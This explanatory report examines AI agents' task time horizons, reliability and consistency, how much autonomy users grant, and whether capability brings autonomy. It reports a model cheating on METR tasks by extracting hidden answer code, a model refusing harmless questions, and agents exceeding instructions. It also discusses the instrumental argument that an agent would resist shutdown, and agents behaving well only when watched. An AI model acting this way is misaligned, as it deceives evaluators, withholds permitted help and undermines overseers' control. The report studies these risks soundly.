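In March 2025, researchers at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, proposed measuring models by the length of task they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

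1. Time people. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
2. Run the agent. It attempts every task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating.
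3. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, in minutes, and researchers fit a and b to the agent's results. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, the curve crosses 50% where log₂ t is 4.2/0.6, or 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The agent has an 86% chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 minutes and a 14% chance of completing one that takes 17 hours. Researchers can calculate other horizons in the same way, and this agent's 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

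The first set of tasks came from software engineering and research and ranged in length from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

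Horizons have since grown faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months takes five doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's figure of 3.6 months.

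The 2025 paper's long-run trend pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach that length around September 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and nobody yet has a good set of month-long tasks to test it with.

### METR's own cautions

A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model fails half the time on tasks at the 27-hour length, so not every shorter task is safe to hand over.

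In January 2026 METR published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors. It gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another.

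The choice of tasks matters even more. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of two to six minutes for that kind of work. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic score, whereas an employee's work often depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a body of code. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours.

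The tests have repeatedly become too easy to measure the strongest models well. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. Because few tasks were hard enough to separate the best models, small changes in the analysis had larger effects. In March METR explained that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks, so it and the 50-minute figure from March 2025 are results from different tests.

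The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical workers, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles the estimated length of every task also doubles every model's horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's score. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger contractors, though, which might distort the trend and which the reanalysis couldn't test.

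Cheating can also affect a model's measured time horizon. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

Models do worse on tasks that need judgment, which can't be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks that METR added in November. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models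 are improving on hard-to-score tasks, and that they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

### A half-life for agents

LeCun's argument predicts a particular shape for the decline in success as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared that shape with METR's first results. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means the work a person does in a minute. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

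P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

T is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours would complete half of 27-hour tasks, a quarter of 54-hour tasks and an eighth of 81-hour tasks.

By the same formula, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that gives 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. Someone who can tolerate just one failure in a hundred could therefore hand over only much shorter jobs than the 27-hour figure suggests.

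Ord found that this simple model explained METR's 2025 data well. But METR's 80% horizons are shorter than it predicts, and in these three cases the difference is greatest for the newest model:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 1 minute 17 seconds | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
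| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The GPT-5 figures appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Opus 4.6 figures are METR's estimates from February 2026, before it corrected the modeling mistake. METR's 80% horizons aren't fully independent measurements, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Better results on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

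METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his new conclusion that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. Other analyses used a formula that allows for this, the Weibull curve:

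P(success) = e^−(t/s)^κ

Here s sets the time scale and κ (kappa) the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's first model, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. One analysis estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of 27 hours, lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 reduces the 80% horizon from 8.7 hours to 4.1 hours, and the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to 84 seconds. Estimates of what a model can do almost without fail therefore depend heavily on a curve that researchers have fitted mainly to much lower success rates.

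Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task, because differences between tasks also produce a falling failure rate. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. It would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. Success hardly falls between 10 and 20 hours because the agent has already failed nearly all the tasks with the one-hour half-life.

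METR's data show large differences in success rate between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt at each task, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a one-hour task as once at a four-hour task, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of suitable and unsuitable ones. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría, in an analysis that Zhao discusses, found that the ordinary horizon in METR's data was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this means that the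 failure rate rises during a task, because a task 2.4 times as long is as risky as four attempts at the shorter one.

Even that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which software could check each step. In four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the prompt asked for twice as many steps in total. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the effect. The assumption fails at least for that task, so neither a falling nor a rising failure rate is well established for agents in general.

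### Unaided success in OpenAI's own research

Company records show how models perform on real work, as opposed to tasks designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

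If the typical task in that group took three hours, a constant failure rate would make the 50% horizon about 2 hours 40 minutes, a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and the 80% horizon about 52 minutes. The actual 80% horizon seems to be shorter. Ratios in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) put it at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. METR's data show the same pattern, though the two OpenAI figures may cover different months or tasks.

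Naam concludes that charts based on METR's results badly mislead people about real work, and calculates that they overstate OpenAI's 80% horizon by a factor of 133, giving 26.7 hours instead of 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general index of model ability. METR has only now measured about 27 hours for 50% success, so its 80% figure must be well below that. Some tasks in a company's records may also be impossible, as Naam discusses, whereas METR tries to remove faulty tasks. The gap is still large. Ord's lower prediction of 8.7 hours, which is probably still too high, is more than 40 times as long as 12 minutes.

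### Small gains and repeated mistakes

The compounding argument also works in a model's favor. If p is the chance of getting each step right, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is:

number of steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, this gives 69 steps. At 99.9% it gives 693, and at 99.99% it gives 6,931. On a test of single steps, a model that rose from 99% to 99.9% would seem to have almost stopped improving, but it could complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). This effect may explain how horizons could grow so quickly while scores on some short-question tests were leveling off.

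The formula assumes, as LeCun did, that the error rate is constant and that errors are never corrected, so the team tested what happens in practice. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every round they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, only that the model keep carrying out these steps.

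Larger models kept the total right for many more rounds, even when small models were almost perfect in the first round. But accuracy in each round fell as the rounds went on. This could have been because the conversation grew longer or because the models could see their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy in a later round. The models made more new errors as the share of wrong earlier answers rose.

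This is not very surprising, because a language model learns to continue text in the way it began, and a page of wrong sums is more likely to continue with a wrong sum than a page of right ones. But it means that errors are not independent, as had been assumed, and that long tasks are harder than that assumption implies. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it and could also do far more steps in one go. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

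A model adding numbers from a list has little chance of noticing a mistake, since nothing in the task reveals one. Agents that use tools get more help noticing mistakes. The agents that Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning recovered from inserted errors much better than the original models did. This is good evidence that agents can learn to repair mistakes, and so that the compounding argument's most important assumption no longer holds for them. But the trained agent, a small model, still failed more than 60% of the programming tasks that began with an error.

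### Two long proofs

Agents can work longest when they have a reliable way to detect wrong steps, such as a proof checker in formal mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2). Dozens of agents directed by one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

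In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

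By LeCun's formula, agents that could not repair their mistakes would have needed an error rate of about one page in 21,600 to have an even chance of getting all 15,000 pages right. The checker made such accuracy unnecessary, because an agent could get a page wrong many times as long as it eventually got it right.

Neither project shows that a model has a horizon of 11 or 24 days. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. A formal proof divides into thousands of smaller results, and an agent can fail to prove one without invalidating the others. The results aren't fully independent, since they and the definitions have to fit together at the end, but a failure does much less damage than it would in a single 24-day chain of steps.

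The agents also had human help. Mathematicians had already published proofs of both theorems, which the agents could follow. People chose the projects and directed the agents while they worked. In METR's tests, by contrast, an agent gets its instructions at the start and then works alone. Still, 11 days of one researcher's time is very little human labor for a proof that nobody had fully formalized before.

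In November, Anthropic's newest model needed 30 hours for Fermat's Last Theorem, about a ninth of the earlier time. The September version was already public, so the two times do not accurately measure how much the models had improved.

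## Whether more capability brings more autonomy, 2023 to 2026

Claude was capable of working on Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 hours, but it did so because someone chose the theorem and let the run continue. If that person had required approval for each step, the same model could have spent much of that time waiting. Researchers disagree about whether people will still decide whether to allow such long runs as models improve.

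### The main positions

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating a system's autonomy separately from its capability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) They described six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person does everything. At the next four, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert. At the highest, an AI agent is fully autonomous.

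Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users choose which level to use. For example, a driving instructor would still want a learner to take the wheel even if cars could drive themselves everywhere. They also expected general systems to be better at some tasks than others, so that a model might work more autonomously on the tasks it does best, which is roughly what has happened with software.

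Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, loosened the link further. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, which makes it a decision for the developer. A program that can only do sums, but runs all day with nobody watching, is highly autonomous in this sense. To show that ability doesn't fix the level, they imagined one agent, with the same model and tools throughout, handling a request to research the economic impact of generative AI:

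| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, but stops when it is stuck or needs consent for an important step |
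| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent or shut it down, but the agent never asks for anything |

Companies that use agents have begun to write this distinction into their rules. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for a large enterprise, rates what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. The capability rating limits the permission rating but does not determine it.

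*Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several autonomy scales, notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such evaluations can't show whether capability brings autonomy, because they use capability to measure autonomy.

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that capability itself creates pressure towards independence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Suppose an agent's goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It could deliver more with extra vans, and it would deliver none if someone switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire vans and prevent a shutdown, although nobody gave it either goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would similarly help with almost any goal. A weak agent might not notice these reasons or be able to act on them, but a capable one could.

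Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes this argument seriously. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a capable system that wouldn't act at all. One of its two parts would produce theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could also help restrain ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would do harm, and software could block the action if that chance was too high.

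If this worked, capability could keep growing without autonomy. But a system that answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, take that action and repeat. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would push developers to do this, because agents are more useful than tools. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) accepts some agents but argues that the risks grow as people give up more control.

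Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in control of AI. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, which took decades to spread because organizations had to change how they worked. They argue that an ability gives a system no power until someone deploys it, and that firms have good reason not to deploy what they can't control. They expect a growing share of human work to be directing and overseeing AI.

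### Easy questions, asked again and again

Working without help requires consistency, because nobody is there to catch an occasional failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools. The researchers then calculated how often a model would give 16 right answers in a row, four to each question in a group:

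score for a group = product over its four questions of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of right answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four of them. If a model gets one of the 24 answers wrong, it scores 5/15 on that question and 1 on each of the others, so the group's score falls from 100% to 33%.

| Model | One answer right | Four right to the same question | Sixteen right across a group |
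|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The best five models, shown in the first five rows, averaged 86% in the last column. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, models with a 97% success rate would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. They did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions.

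GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of a model failing the same questions repeatedly. It got 97.8% of single answers right and, given four attempts, would get at least one right on 97.9% of questions. It therefore failed about 2% of the questions nearly every time and almost never failed the rest. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

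Kelly and colleagues overstate what Astra can do when they conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. They base this on the models solving at least one question in nearly every group, but a model that can answer one question in a group may still be unable to answer another. Giving Astra four attempts also hardly improved its score.

Consistency rose with capability. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of single answers that were correct rose by about 8 points, and the score for 16 correct answers in a row rose by 24. But general ability doesn't determine the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads the AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge but comes ninth here, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions. Google's mid-range model, Gemini 4 Neon, did better than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

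Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers in a row from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, models answered a more familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed.

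These rates don't apply to everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Four human testers each answered the first question in every group, and 90.8% of their answers were right, even after the team dropped questions that more than one of them had missed. The best models scored higher on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 right answers in a row, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than models.

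### Reliability over many steps

An agent has more opportunities to be inconsistent than a model that answers one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and in files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks.

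Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

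The result depends partly on how they defined consistency. For a task that an agent completes with frequency p:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it three times in five has become more useful but less consistent. The measure deliberately separates consistency from success, so scores can stay flat even if agents dependably complete many more tasks, as the growth in METR's 80% time horizons suggests they do.

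Consistency still affects how much work people can hand over. Suppose two agents each process 90% of invoices correctly. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, and the other fails on a random tenth. A firm can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest alone, but someone has to check every invoice the second agent processes.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. They accept this for a model that is always right, but reply that current agents are far from that. The newest models they consider, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now a generation old. The best models are getting close to always being right on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, but not on long jobs, as the 46% success rate on OpenAI's own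 research tasks indicates.

An agent could also make up for its failures by recognizing them in time to ask for help. In the Princeton study, agents' average confidence moved closer to their success rates, but on the general tasks their confidence became no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat this as the same kind of problem as a confident false answer, since in both cases the system goes ahead when it should have stopped. They cite evidence that language models are three times less likely than people to ask what someone means. Guessing at a vague instruction can have larger consequences than inventing a birthday, because an agent may spend hours building on the guess.

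### How much freedom users give agents

The best public evidence on user approval of agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

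Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it stops.) They seem to have changed how they supervise it. Beginners check every action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something looks wrong.

Beginners and experienced users could choose from the same models, so differences in the models' ability are unlikely to explain why experienced users approved actions automatically twice as often. This is good evidence that the permission users give a model can change while its capability stays the same. It is weaker evidence that experience builds trust, because people who complete 750 sessions within a few months may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

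The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause, because the increase was steady across model releases. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

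The steady increase supports this only modestly, because Anthropic's chart averages over seven days, which would soften any jump, and users need time to discover what a new model can do. Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which it accepts doesn't measure running time. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar claims that models have unused ability. All three companies earn money when customers delegate more.

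People now delegate much larger jobs to AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, as estimated by a model, rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts the new share at 25.6%, which implies about 3% at the start of the year. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures count requests, whether or not the agent succeeded.

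*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines when businesses use AI, based on data from the finance company Ramp. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of the tokens businesses use in a week. Sunday's share instead fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of company card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

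The data are stronger evidence that people start the work than that they supervise it. An agent that works alone for six hours on a Tuesday would leave the same weekly pattern as one that asks for approval every minute. Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% to 6.3%, but the number of tokens used on Sundays would still have grown if total use rose by more than 56%. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses have handed most of their AI use to agents that run day and night.

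### Ability, trust and liability

A person may stay involved in an agent's work because the agent would otherwise fail, because nobody knows whether it would fail, or because someone has to be accountable for the result. Making models more capable directly addresses only the first reason.

How much freedom an agent should have depends on the stakes as well as its error rate. Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, each mistake costs $50, and having a clerk check a refund costs $2. The expected loss is 50 cents per refund, so the firm saves money by letting the agent work unchecked. If the same agent proposes a change to a customer database, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $100. A $2 check is then well worth making, and the agent should have less freedom in this job even though it is far more reliable at it.

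People seem to reserve some of their checks for actions that matter. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. But human involvement was less common for complex actions (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Checking every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people may stop approving each one for reasons unrelated to trust. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the work later.

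The reasons for stopping help show which limits a more capable model could overcome. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%). Other reasons were a vague request (13%), a missing password or other access (12%), and a need for approval (11%). A better model could make some of those choices itself, but it couldn't supply a password or know an unstated preference. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical information or correct a mistake (32%), which more often points to a limit of ability.

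The agent also asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can detect difficulty to some degree, though Anthropic hasn't shown that the questions came at the right moments. OpenAI describes a related design in GPT-6 Astra, which can ask a question, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and wait for a reply only when the decision is important.

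*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of its own staff, which found that interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for someone to reply. By August 2026, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour their users worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the working week. Staff started building tools to manage their agents, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

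The law adds another reason for keeping people involved, because an agent can't pay a fine. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined the lawyers and their firm for submitting cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund. A firm that remains liable for an agent's mistakes may want a person to sign off on the agent's work even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for expert work where the stakes are high and someone must be accountable.

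None of this guarantees that approval will last, because firms can insure against mistakes, legislators can change the rules, and a competitor may accept more risk. Capability also increases autonomy indirectly, because users have reason to check an agent less when it keeps succeeding. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater capability probably does lead people to permit more autonomy, at a pace that depends on how much harm errors cause and who bears it.

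### Aims that nobody assigned

Some definitions of autonomy require more than unsupervised work. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes an international standard under which an autonomous system can modify its intended use or its goal without outside intervention or control. By that definition, an agent that spends 30 hours proving an assigned theorem isn't autonomous.

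Ordinary use shows little evidence of such independence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and used a model to identify who made each important decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and when the job is done). Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

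Claude made the remaining 30% of planning decisions, a substantial share, but it made them within jobs that users had started. A prompt from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice's. The people best able to direct the agent therefore delegated the most, which suggests that delegating more doesn't mean giving up direction.

The study attributed decisions to the user or to Claude, but it did not test whether Claude was pursuing hidden aims or aims it had chosen itself. It also left out sessions that ran without a user present. It is therefore good evidence about who plans ordinary coding work, but it does little to show that models never develop aims of their own.

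Agents sometimes exceed their instructions, although OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did this much less often in its tests than the previous model. This behavior fits the early steps of the argument from instrumental goals, in which an agent does whatever helps with its task, but it doesn't show a lasting drive for resources or independence. To show such a drive, researchers would need to see an agent pursue the same unrequested goal across unrelated tasks, including when doing so made the assigned task harder.

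Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't require an agent to choose its own aims. The parcel agent resists a shutdown to achieve the goal its owner gave it. An agent could therefore be dangerous without being autonomous in this third sense, and a finding that models don't invent goals would not refute the argument. The danger depends on whether training produces systems that pursue a goal so single-mindedly that they override people's other wishes.

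Narayanan and Kapoor think people would notice such a system early. Before a company gave an agent control of anything important, the agent would have to prove itself on smaller jobs, and one that took instructions too literally would fail them. This is persuasive for clumsy failures, which customers would notice, but less so for an agent that can tell when people are watching and behaves well only then. The disagreement is about how reliably good behavior on small jobs predicts good behavior on large ones, and usage data can't settle that.

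### The argument from origin

People wrote most of the original text, designed the training and chose what to reward, but this doesn't rule out a model working unaided. Although AlphaGo Zero's developers supplied the rules of Go and the learning method, the program needed no human help during a game.

How a model was trained also does not determine whether a person must approve its actions. Two companies can run identical copies of a model, one with a person confirming every payment and the other with no checks.

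The argument is stronger for aims. A model's aims come from its training data, rewards or instructions, so in one sense it never sets its own. But people's aims also have causes they didn't choose, including their genes and upbringing, and we still call people autonomous. Cases of reward hacking also show that people can set a model's rewards without controlling what it pursues.

The best argument on the other side is that models still depend on people. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so when it keeps failing at something, such as counting objects in a picture, it can't practice until it succeeds. Somebody has to notice the failure, build suitable tasks and train a new version. People also supply the chips and electricity, and can withdraw them. On this view, an agent is like a contractor who can work alone for a week but depends on the client for the tools, the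 site and any further training.

This is a serious reason to doubt that today's agents are fully independent, and it fits the evidence that they fail in unexpected places. But it depends on the work people still do, and would be weaker if they stopped doing it. Agents already write most of the code at some laboratories and can do parts of post-training. If they also began to find their own weaknesses, build tasks to correct them and run the training without approval, they could keep improving without people, even though people wrote the text that the first models learned from.
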